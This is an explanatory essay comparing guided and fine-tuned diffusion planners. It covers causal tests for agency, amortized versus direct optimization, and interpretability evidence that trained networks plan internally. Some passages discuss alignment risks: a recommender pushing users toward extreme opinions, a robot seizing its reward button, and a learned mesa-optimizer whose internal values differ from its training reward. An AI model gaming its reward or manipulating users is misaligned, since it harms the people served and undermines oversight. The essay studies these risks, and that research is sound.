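The causal model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for position, q for getting the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. An experimenter changes p or q and checks whether the decision rule changes too. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the changed mechanism to the decision rule in a diagram called a mechanised causal graph.

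The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change. A mouse that learns only from earlier trials can't adapt if the experimenter moves the cheese in a single trial. Changing q affects every trial, so the experimenter can wait until the mouse has finished learning and then compare its old and new rules.

Two more checks separate the mouse's goal from its means. In the first, the experimenter makes finding the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to reach the cheese. In the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. Changing q should then leave the decision rule the same, because neither choice makes the mouse more likely to find the cheese. If the rule still changed, the cause would have to be something other than the consequences of choosing.

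### Thermostats and trained policies

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But designers who knew about the alteration would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone isn't.

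Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Most learned policies would change only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so they count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy. They accept that considering how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

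One of their examples shows why this matters for safety. In a 2021 paper, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. This was meant to stop the recommender from pushing users toward extreme opinions, which make clicks easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues show that this can fail if the developer trains the user model on past clicks. A change in how recommendations influence people then changes the click data, the user model and finally the recommender's policy. This connection runs through training, so a diagram of a single recommendation leaves it out.

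### Changing a reward in the three-plan example

The three-plan example makes it easy to apply Kenton and colleagues' test to guided and fine-tuned diffusion models, although they do not do so themselves. Suppose plan C becomes harmful and its reward drops from 5 to −5, while plans A and B keep their rewards of 0 and 2. With λ=1, the new weights for A, B and C are 0.900, 0.665 and 0.00007.

| System | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Average reward after the change |
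|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, with the new reward | 0.575 | 0.425 | under 0.001 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned on the old reward, then frozen | 0.295 | 0.218 | 0.487 | −2.00 |
| Fine-tuned again from the base model | 0.575 | 0.425 | under 0.001 | 0.85 |

The guided system adapts as soon as it receives the new reward. The frozen model still picks plan C in 48.7% of runs. Retraining restores the match, so the fine-tuned model and its training process together pass the test.

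The guided system also passes the check in which choices make no difference. If all three plans have the same reward, the sampler draws from the base distribution, whether that reward is 0 or 5. The reward changes the sampling distribution only when it differs between plans.

When the developer retrains the model on a new reward, either the KL penalty must refer to the original base model, or the new reward must contain only the difference from the old one, which is −10 for plan C and zero for the others. If the developer uses the tuned model as the base and applies the full new reward, the old and new rewards add up to 0, 4 and 0, and plan B comes up 84% of the time.

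Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every variable correctly under several assumptions, including that agents always maximize expected utility. A guided sampler doesn't always maximize, since it often picks plan A even though plan B has a higher reward. As a result, it responds to more changes. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a mouse that maximizes its chance of cheese still goes right every time, but a mouse that weights each direction by the exponential of its chance of cheese goes from choosing right 60% of the time to 52%.

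### Changes that guidance misses

A guided sampler adapts only to changes reflected in its reward function or its model of the world. If removing a bridge makes plan C harmful but the reward network still gives the plan a 5, the guided system picks it 48.7% of the time, just like the frozen one.

The same is true of the robot's own dynamics. Diffuser's trajectory model learned from past data how actions change the robot's state. If a technician reverses a motor, Diffuser will observe the wrong movement and replan, but the new plan will contain the same mistake. In a mechanised causal graph of Diffuser, an arrow would run from the reward function to the distribution of plans, but none would run from the motor. The plans would reflect the reversed motor only if someone retrained the trajectory model.

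*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent performing well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Adapting to a new reward function is a much narrower ability, so it doesn't show that a guided planner has such a model.

A critic could also object that the reward function is part of the guided planner, so replacing it creates a different planner instead of changing the planner's environment. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every judgement about agency depends on such choices, including where to draw a system's boundary and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that their labels depend on which variables the model includes.

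*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept a similar conclusion, arguing that neither behavioural tests nor probes of a network's internals can measure goal-directedness objectively.

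The comparison between the two planners holds wherever we draw the boundary. Replacing the reward function changes the guided planner's choices at once, but the fine-tuned planner keeps making the same choices until someone retrains it.

### Identical networks with different histories

Fine-tuning a network on a reward can produce the same function as training one from scratch on samples that happen to follow the tilted distribution. Both networks fail Kenton and colleagues' test when considered apart from their training, but only the fine-tuned one had a training process that would have responded to a different reward. It may seem odd that this difference matters, since the history can't affect what either network does next.

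The training history helps predict what later versions will do. If the reward changes and each developer repeats their original training method, only the first network will change. Someone who holds the relocation view can therefore accept that the two networks are equally agentic in themselves and still distinguish between the larger systems that produced them.

Some philosophers give history a stronger role. Fred Dretske held that behaviour counts as action only if learning has connected it to an internal state that tracks something in the world. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition. Butlin (2022) recounts in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or design could establish the same connection. One reply is that if evolution or design were enough, thermostats and plants whose flowers change colour with the season would also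 count as agents. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying but accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument.

Butlin adds that the learning must be of the right kind. Reinforcement learning can teach a system to choose an output because it makes later rewards possible. Supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct output for each input, doesn't do this. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning.

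Butlin holds that the right training gives the resulting system goals of its own. Kenton and colleagues also consider training important, but they hold that the frozen policy is generally not an agent without the process that trained it.

Butlin's criterion is hard to apply to diffusion models. Fine-tuning on a reward resembles reinforcement learning, because each denoising step affects the next input and training adjusts early steps according to the final reward. Distillation, which trains a network to copy a guided sampler's results, is closer to supervised learning. If both methods converge to the same network, then under Butlin's criterion one copy could be an agent and the other not. Kenton and colleagues' test treats the two copies the same, since both fail it on their own and both were created by processes that respond to the reward.

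### Adapting without new weights

A frozen network can pass the test if it receives the relevant information as an input. Suppose a developer trains one network on many rewards and includes a description of the current reward in its input. When the reward for plan C changes from 5 to −5, an accurate network lowers its probability of picking plan C from 48.7% to almost zero, with no change to its weights. So fine-tuning moves the objective entirely into training only if it builds in one fixed reward.

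Other cases are less clear. Suppose a frozen network controls the mouse, sees the cheese and always heads toward it. If the cheese moves to the other side, the network turns to follow it, using the same rule. If the ice changes so that p falls to 0.25, the network reaches the cheese only 25% of the time, whereas heading away would succeed 75% of the time. If the network also had a memory of its earlier attempts, it might reverse direction after slipping several times. Its behaviour would then have adapted to the ice, although its weights had not changed.

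Whether this counts as a new decision rule depends on whether the experimenter treats the memory as part of the rule or as another input. Abel and colleagues argue that any policy can count as either adaptive or fixed, depending on a choice like this. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues follow up the work on discovering agents in *Agency from a causal perspective*, where they treat adaptation as a matter of degree and note that users can teach language models some things in the prompt.

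A later definition puts more weight on the trained system. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies. An agent is robustly capable if it gives the best policy for every change. Their example is an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and always reads zero. Once a robustly capable reporter learns about the fault, it ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from its other measurements.

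Everitt and Jonathan Richens worked on both this paper and *Discovering Agents*, but in this paper training produces an agent rather than being part of one. Even the frozen three-plan model is formally an agent under the new definition, which allows a map that gives the same policy for every change. But the model isn't robustly capable, because it keeps choosing plan C after the reward drops to −5.

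### How far back to trace the objective

If a thermostat and its designers together form an agent, the same reasoning seems to apply to almost any artefact, such as a chair, which a carpenter would have made differently if people were twice as tall. In the comments on *Discovering agents*, a LessWrong post about the paper, Roman Leventov objects that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to include the process that created them. Ryan Carey asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers.

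Everitt replies that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. Similarly, a thermostat "inherits its agency" from the people who designed it. Everitt contrasts these cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. People are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

Inherited agency is a weak basis for deciding which objects are dangerous, because chairs have it too. It is more useful when combined with the time a system takes to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system responds to a change, and their examples range from a person putting on a coat to a species evolving warmer fur. The guided planner adapts on its next run. A planner that a company retrains every night adapts within a day, and one that nobody plans to retrain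 may never adapt. These last two planners could have identical weights today, but the objective is still shaping future behaviour only in the one being retrained.

### Who is answerable for the objective

In the guided design, whoever supplies the reward at run time chooses the objective and can change it quickly, for good or ill. In the three-plan example, giving plan C a reward 9.2 higher than the others makes the system choose it 99% of the time. The developer remains responsible for the base model and for any limits on the rewards that users can supply.

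In the fine-tuned design, whoever ran the training chose the reward, λ and the base model. Friedl and colleagues likewise treat the training objective as the developers' choice. A company that downloads only the tuned weights can't work out the original reward from them, so holding the developer to account requires a record of the training.

The two designs also need different kinds of testing. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that people can inspect and test a fixed policy before using it, but if a system creates policies at run time, they must verify the policy generator. A tester needs to check only one set of probabilities for the frozen three-plan model, but has to consider every reward a user might supply to the guided system. Foster also asks who may create or modify an agent's goal, which under guidance depends on who has access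 to the reward function.

Many real systems combine the two designs. The developer is then responsible for the reward stored in the weights, and the operator for the one added at run time. For example, an operator who can't retrain the three-plan model can add guidance with a reward of −10 for plan C and zero for the others, which produces the corrected probabilities of 0.575, 0.425 and almost zero. If plan C becomes harmful only after training, the developer may have done nothing wrong. The duty to respond then falls on whoever can detect the change and can retrain the model, guide it or stop using it.

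## The view that an amortized system is a different kind of optimizer

A guided planner responds to a new reward because it works out each plan afresh, while a frozen fine-tuned planner applies a mapping fixed during training. According to the third answer about agency, these are two kinds of optimization that carry different risks even when the planners make the same choices.

### Direct and amortized optimization

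The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who also co-wrote the 2020 classification of iterative and amortized methods, drew this distinction for AI safety in 2022. A direct optimizer searches for a good answer when a new situation s comes up. In a simplified notation that one reader suggested, it finds

a*(s) = the answer a with the highest reward R(s,a)

An amortized optimizer learns from a dataset of situations paired with good answers. Training finds the weights φ that minimize

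the average of L( a*, f_φ(s) ) over the dataset

where f_φ is the network and L measures how far its answer is from the good one. Answering a new situation then takes only an evaluation of f_φ, and the program no longer needs R.

In chess, a direct optimizer needs only the rules and enough computing power to search a new tree of moves on every turn. An amortized network skips the search but needs millions of example games. Reinforcement learning has the same division between model-based methods, which plan with a model of the environment, and model-free methods, which learn a policy or how good each option is and then act without planning.

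Many strong systems combine search with amortization. The Go program AlphaGo searches, but it uses a trained network to guide which moves it explores. Millidge thinks people also do both, acting out of habit most of the time and planning when a problem is new and important. Because producing each answer by amortization takes so little compute, Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mostly amortized hybrid.

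Diffuser with its reward gradient is already such a hybrid, because training fixes both of its networks and only the repeated adjustment of the current plan happens at run time. Fine-tuning amortizes that adjustment too, so the comparison is between a partly amortized planner and a more fully amortized one.

### What more computation does

Millidge argues that the two kinds of optimizer fail in different ways. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, because a longer search may find a new kind of answer, so its safety depends on the reward. An amortized optimizer's behaviour in a new situation depends on how its network generalizes. Current networks generalize poorly far from their training data, so the dataset matters as well as the reward. If the dataset makes unsafe answers very unlikely, a more accurate network should be safer, and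 the main remaining danger is that it generalizes wrongly.

One reader compared this with two ways of using a reward on a language model. A developer can fine-tune the model on the reward, or leave the model unchanged, sample many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The three-plan example shows that the effect of extra sampling depends on how the system picks from its samples. The table gives the chance of getting plan C, which has the highest reward.

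| Plans drawn from the base model | Keep the plan with the highest reward | Pick a plan with probability proportional to exp(reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 36% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 47% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 49% |

With keeping the best plan, more computation makes the choice more extreme, as Millidge describes. With weighted picking, more computation brings the result closer to the tilted distribution but no further. Guidance with a fixed λ has the same limit, so more computation makes it more accurate but not more extreme. In this example, exact guidance never raises a plan's probability by more than a factor of about 49. An operator who wants more extreme plans has to raise λ.

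Millidge's account of amortized systems also needs adjusting for fine-tuning on a reward. It describes a network fitted to a fixed dataset, but adjoint matching trains on samples from the model it is tuning, and these shift toward high reward during training. Another reader pointed out that reinforcement learning in general can use extra computation to generate new experience. The training data can then include the unwanted solutions that a search would find, and removing them may be as hard as restricting the search.

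Millidge also suggests that scaling laws, which relate a network's accuracy to its size and the amount of training data, could make its behaviour in unfamiliar situations predictable. A third reader doubted this because nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations where accuracy would need to be measured.

The broadest objection is that everything can be phrased as modelling a distribution, so describing a system that way doesn't make it safe. The tilted distribution, for example, may give most of its weight to harmful plans.

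In one of Millidge's examples, the training distribution does limit what the model can do. Suppose someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. A model that perfectly fits today's text will produce what people today would write in reply, since no real textbook from 2100 could be in its data. A diffusion planner's base model imposes a similar limit, but it applies equally to exact guidance and exact fine-tuning.

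### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, makes a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. His argument is about policy-gradient methods, which are model-free algorithms that make actions more likely if high rewards followed them.

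In one of Turner's examples, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the calculations that led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and grasping it. The robot may later learn that the button delivers the reward, but its training has never strengthened a plan to press it. Turner therefore expects the robot to put rubbish away rather than seize the button. Selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues it. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, but they mostly pursue other things.

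The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Planning systems are the clearest candidates because they evaluate possible actions while deciding. Turner suggests the key factor is probably how much of a system's computation goes into run-time search. By that standard, a guided planner is closer to a reward optimizer than a fine-tuned planner is.

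However, Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices, and a system can meet that definition without representing reward internally. Suppose plan A completes the task but a faulty reward network scores it 0, while plan C does nothing useful and scores 5. The guided system and the exactly fine-tuned one pick plan C equally often, so Turner's definition doesn't distinguish them.

The argument is stronger when training is incomplete. Policy-gradient training can't teach a model to favour a plan that the model never samples, and even a hundred draws from the base model can easily miss plan C. A guided system that misses plan C on one run could still find it on the next, whereas a model frozen after that training may never favour it.

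Turner has since withdrawn one supporting argument, which depended on a system learning about rewards only late in its training. Language models learn about rewards from text before reward training begins, so reward training could strengthen reasoning aimed at the reward. The correction matters less for a trajectory model trained only on robot movements.

### Can a network learn to search?

Amortized training might also produce a direct optimizer inside the network, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer in 2019. Millidge granted this possibility in a postscript, because the best way to predict the answer to some problems may be to solve them. But Millidge thought powerful mesa-optimizers would be hard to form in current networks, which pass each input through a fixed number of layers without looping back. Several readers considered this too confident.

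Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a definition that helps in judging the evidence. A policy plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to favoured outcomes. The goals, predictions and plans can all be implicit in the weights and activations. Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how far model-free policies plan in this way.

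Much of the evidence since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the game without giving it a model of the rules or a search procedure. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. It solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for a system with a built-in procedure for simulating the future.

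Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. For example, they tested whether the network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, and it did. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planning process almost perfectly. The same question applies to an exactly fine-tuned planner.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) later trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted where the player would come from next, and another predicted which way the next box would leave. The researchers found that the stored plans affect what the network does. When they edited the activations so that the plan followed a longer route than the network would normally choose, the player took that route in 90% to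 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when the edits came from untrained probes. For box routes, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32%.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict more than 90% of the network's box movements 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. When the researchers made it wait six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early circles disappeared, which suggests that circling gives it more time to plan. They found no sign that the network compares whole plans by value, but they had low confidence in this negative result.

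A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism:

- The network stores planned moves in 59 channels of its memory. One type of channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will go right.
- Some of its weights extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
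- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
- When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%.

This network fits the definition from Ngo and colleagues because it predicts where pushes will take a box and favours those that lead to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and add that its internal values differ from the training reward because they ignore the cost of each step. The network usually prefers short paths only because those connect to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Training on a reward therefore produced a planner whose internal values don't quite match that reward, which supports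 Turner's view.

### Look-ahead in chess networks

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, is a better test of Millidge's doubt about networks without loops, because the Sokoban network loops and has a memory. Leela's policy network processes a position in a single pass through 15 layers and gives a probability for each move. Normally a tree search then uses those probabilities, but researchers can study the network alone.

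*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that a chess network represents future moves and that its choice of move depends on them in some positions. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evaluates several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position. A network therefore doesn't need a loop to look ahead, although a fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute.

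Leela also shows how amortizing a search can go wrong. Its training program plays games using tree search, and the policy network learns to reproduce how often the search visited each move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move each layer favours. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output was wrong. They call these forgotten puzzles, and many require sacrificing a piece.

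Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. To test whether this caused the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in their main set.

The training objective did not cause these failures. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so a good imitation of the search would have found that move too. Even a very short search would often have helped, because in 97.0% of the puzzles Leela's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. The full program solves these puzzles with enough tree search.

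This is good evidence for the third view. The policy network is an amortized version of a search, and it departs from that search in unusual positions because of tendencies that make sense in ordinary games. The detailed tests cover only one network, but they show how a fine-tuned planner could match a guided one on common cases and fail on rare ones. They also complicate the safety argument, because finding a search inside a network doesn't guarantee that its output will follow the search.

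### Denoising as a loop

A fine-tuned diffusion model still has the loop that Millidge thought ordinary networks lacked, because each denoising step runs the network again on the plan from the previous step. In a postscript, Millidge allows for optimizers that form across several such passes, for example when a language model writes text that it reads in later passes.

The unfinished plan is also unusually easy to inspect. At every step, researchers can calculate the average finished plan from the network's velocity, so they can watch the plan change without training a probe.

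But a loop is not necessarily a search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. In an exactly fine-tuned sampler, the early draft is an average over many possible plans, and random noise determines which one emerges. Fine-tuning has already adjusted the probabilities to reflect the reward, so the loop never has to compare the plans. Adding steps lets the Sokoban network solve more levels, but it only brings the diffusion sampler closer to a distribution that training has already fixed.

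If a fine-tuned planner does search, it more likely does so inside each network call. To give the right velocity for an unfamiliar starting position, the network has to estimate the average of the good plans still possible, and it might do this by working out where different moves lead.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence on diffusion policies, which the Sokoban and chess studies of network internals did not examine. It tests performance rather than internals. Its chess model takes the current position and fills in a row of blanks with its next move and the moves and positions that would follow. After training on 10,000 games labelled by Stockfish, a strong chess program, the model chose Stockfish's move 41.3% of the time. A network of the same design that predicted only the next move matched Stockfish 22.1% of the time, and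 adding a tree search with 100 simulations to such networks raised the figure to 27.3%.

Ye and colleagues then varied the futures that the model learned to predict.

| Future in the training data | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they really lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

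Most of the gain comes from learning what moves do to the board. This fits the idea that the model looks ahead, but predicting positions may instead teach the network the rules of chess better, without the predicted future influencing the chosen move. Adding layers also improved accuracy more than adding denoising steps did, which suggests that most of the useful computation happens within each call to the network. The model learned by copying Stockfish, so the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning on a reward would add.

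A more direct test would apply the methods of Bush and colleagues to a trajectory model before and after fine-tuning. Researchers could look for stored predictions of where a plan leads, edit them, and see whether the finished plan changes. They would need to test the base model because it already has to make the beginning of a plan fit its end. If the base model searches inside each call, the guided and fine-tuned planners probably both keep that search, and fine-tuning removes only the reward-guided adjustment around it.

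## Whether real systems reach the shared target

Real systems often miss the tilted distribution, because guidance only estimates the h-function and fine-tuning stops before it converges. The three views about agency first disagree over how much this matters. Someone who judges systems by their behaviour has to compare real systems' samples, because a shared optimum doesn't guarantee that the samples will be similar. Someone who thinks an amortized optimizer is a different kind of optimizer expects the two methods to miss the target in different ways.

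### Guidance that pushes too hard

*Are we really tilting?* derives the exact effect of averaging exp(λ·r) over only k simulated samples in the plug-in estimate, for a normal base model and the reward −(x−a)².

With k=1, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the estimate of log h is λ times the reward of one simulated sample. Over many small steps the random errors average out, and the sampler follows the gradient of λ·E[r(x_1) | x_t = x], the average reward times λ.

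The average reward is the reward expected if guidance stopped now and the base model finished the sample. The exact value function also includes the effect of later guidance, so its push at each step is smaller. For this reward, the plug-in push is too large by a factor of 1 + 2λ·s², where s² is the variance of the finished sample given the current point. With a base variance of 1, λ=1 and the memoryless schedule, the factor is almost 3 near the start, 2 at t=0.5 and 1 at the end.

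| Sampler | How far the mean moves toward a | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, λ=1 | 67% | 0.33 |
| One-sample plug-in, λ=1 | 108% | 0.135 |
| One-sample plug-in, λ=0.55 | 77% | 0.33 |
| One-sample plug-in, λ=0.45 | 67% | 0.41 |

At λ=1, the sample mean is beyond a and the variance is much too small. Lowering λ can correct the mean or the variance, but not both. Initial-value bias has the opposite effect, so a sampler with too little noise partly hides these errors.

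Comparing rewards alone would favor the faulty plug-in sampler. When a is 3 units from the base model's mean, plug-in samples earn an average reward of −0.19, while tilted samples earn −1.33. The ranking reverses after subtracting each distribution's KL divergence from the base model, which gives a net value of −5.97 for the plug-in and −3.55 for the tilt.

The gains from simulating more samples grow slowly. *Are we really tilting?* proves that the gap between the k-sample and one-sample results grows at most in proportion to √(log k). Doubling the upper limit on that gap for 10 samples therefore takes 10,000 samples.

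A cheaper repair, reward damping, divides λ by the factor that the plug-in estimate leaves out:

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ·s²), with s² = σ²(1−t)² / ((1−t)² + t²σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the base model's finished samples. In the example, λ_t starts at 1/3 and rises to 1. The result is exactly the tilted distribution when the base model is normal with the same variance in every direction. For other models, the operator tunes σ.

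The paper tests damping on FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. One reward was the brightness of a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere. Undamped guidance brightened the circle by removing a welder from the picture, while damped guidance kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, undamped guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur. Damped guidance left the fur orange and turned the fox's sweater and the background blue. Damping reduced such failures at least as well as averaging over eight simulated samples, with an eighth of the computation per step. The comparison rests on example images, and nobody knows what the exact tilt of FLUX.1 looks like, so it is evidence that damping reduces distortion but doesn't show that the output matches the target.

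### Choosing between distant outcomes

Overshooting happens within one cluster of similar outputs, or mode. Plug-in guidance has the opposite fault when it has to choose between modes.

Suppose the base model's distribution has two equal modes, centred at −a and a, where a > 0. The reward is −R for a negative sample and 0 otherwise. The tilted distribution produces a positive sample with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which is 95% when λR = 3. Plug-in guidance still produces one 50% of the time, however many samples it simulates, because the reward is constant on each side of zero and so provides no gradient.

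Best-of-n sampling runs the sampler n times and keeps the sample with the highest reward. It picks a positive sample with probability 1 − 2^(−n), which is 94% for n=4, close to the tilt, but 99.9% for n=10. Best-of-n can therefore make up for the missing choice between modes, but n has to suit λ, because too large an n picks positive samples more often than the target does.

A completely flat reward is an extreme case, although a robot's reward often has this shape, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. A smoother reward does have a gradient, but the simulated samples mostly fall in the mode the unfinished sample is already heading for. The exact h-function also counts distant modes, and a high enough reward in one of them can dominate the push. In a test on a two-dimensional checkerboard with a reward peaked at one point, the total variance was 0.46 under the exact tilt,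 1.93 with one simulated sample and 1.40 with eight. The estimate left samples too scattered across modes, even though it bunches them too tightly within a mode.

FLUX.1 showed a similar pattern when the reward came from a model that judged whether a neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". Damping improved the reward slightly and best-of-n improved it substantially, which suggests that the starting noise largely determines whether the sign is legible.

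### Guidance that more computation can correct

Some common guidance methods would miss the target even with unlimited computation. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (Geyfman, Draxler et al., 2026) traces this to how they approximate h. One popular shortcut scores the average of the possible finished samples instead of averaging their scores. In the two-output example, where every finished sample is −1 or +1, the average at x=0 is 0, so the shortcut scores an output that never occurs and whose reward is irrelevant. Another shortcut replaces the distribution of possible finished samples with a normal distribution, and drawing more samples from it doesn't correct the resulting error.

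Scaling up a correct push, as classifier-free guidance does, also introduces an error. In the two-output example, doubling λ should change ∇log h at x=0 and t=0.5 from 1.00 to 1.60, but doubling the push gives 2.00. At x=−1, the correct value is 0.49, but doubling the push gives 0.27. Geyfman and colleagues prove that such rescaling always gives the wrong push somewhere unless the reward is constant.

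Their own method draws possible finished samples z₁ to z_K from the current point, weights each by w = exp(λ·r(z)), and steers toward the weighted average:

v(x,t) = ( Σ w_i·z_i / Σ w_i − x ) / (1 − t)

This is the base model's velocity formula with the tilted average in place of the ordinary one. It needs no reward gradient, so it also works with flat rewards, and its bias disappears as K grows. With a small K it errs toward the base model, and when K=1 the only weight cancels and the reward has no effect. At x=0 in the two-output example, the correct weighted average is 0.50, while the estimate averages 0 for K=1, 0.25 for K=2 and 0.45 for K=8.

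Geyfman and colleagues then measured the distance from the target directly, which few studies in this field do. On five statistical problems with known answers, they trained a classifier to distinguish each method's samples from correct ones. The classifier was right 53% of the time on average for the new method, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and between 74% and 87% of the time for four established guidance methods. The established methods generally did not improve with more computation. These problems used simple formulas in place of a trained diffusion model, so the new method could draw the possible finished samples exactly.

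With a trained model, the accuracy takes a lot of computing time. The method took 48 seconds per image to reconstruct black holes from radio-telescope data with K=128, and about six hours with K=65,536. The larger K raised the usual measure of closeness to the true image from 25.36 to 27.08 decibels. An established method reached 26.07 decibels in 45 seconds, so the new one needed several minutes per image to do better.

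### Fine-tuning a robot's actions

Some of the most extensive evidence on fine-tuning comes from robot control. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (Li and Levine, 2026) uses a learned action-value function, or critic, as the reward. The critic Q(s,a) predicts the total future reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Training moves each prediction toward the reward the robot received plus the critic's slightly discounted prediction for the next state.

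The base model is a flow model that has learned to imitate recorded actions. Adjoint matching then trains a second flow model toward

π(a | s) ∝ π_base(a | s) · exp(λ·Q(s,a))

This is the tilted distribution, with a separate tilt for each state. Because Q averages over the world's possible responses, the policy does not favor an action just because it could turn out well by luck. Unlike an image reward, the critic changes throughout training, so the target changes too.

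Li and Levine argue that guidance suits this problem poorly. The critic was trained only on finished actions from a limited dataset, so its gradient at a half-denoised action is unreliable. Their method, QAM, uses the gradient only at finished actions and propagates it back through the base model.

They compared it with earlier methods on 50 simulated tasks from OGBench, a benchmark that includes navigating mazes, moving cubes and solving puzzles. Each method learned only from recorded data. Scores are out of 100 and averaged over 12 training runs.

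| Method | Score | Is its theoretical optimum the tilt? |
|---|---|---|
| QAM | 44 | Yes |
| QAM with the full adjoint instead of the lean one | 35 | Yes |
| Advantage-weighted training (FAWAC) | 8 | Yes |
| Five methods guided by the critic's gradient | 30–39 | Not guaranteed |
| Policy with a single normal distribution (ReBRAC) | 40 | No |
| QAM followed by small edits to each action (QAM-E) | 46 | No |

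The first three methods have the same optimum, yet their scores range from 8 to 44. FAWAC imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic rates above average, and does not use the critic's gradient. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) warns that uneven weights in such methods can make a model's outputs lose variety, which may explain part of FAWAC's low score.

These are task scores, and a method can score well without closely matching the tilted distribution. ReBRAC can't represent a policy with several separate clusters of good actions, but it still beat every guidance-based method. QAM-E earned the highest score by deliberately departing from the tilted distribution. Its edits let the robot take actions that are close to the recorded ones but that the base model would almost never produce. QAM alone scored 100 on a puzzle with a 3×3 grid and 0 on the 4×4 version, where QAM-E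 scored 39.

The table doesn't show whether run-time guidance or fine-tuning works better, either, because the guidance-based group includes QSM, which trains the critic's gradient into the policy network. QSM scored 39, the highest in that group.

### When the critic is wrong

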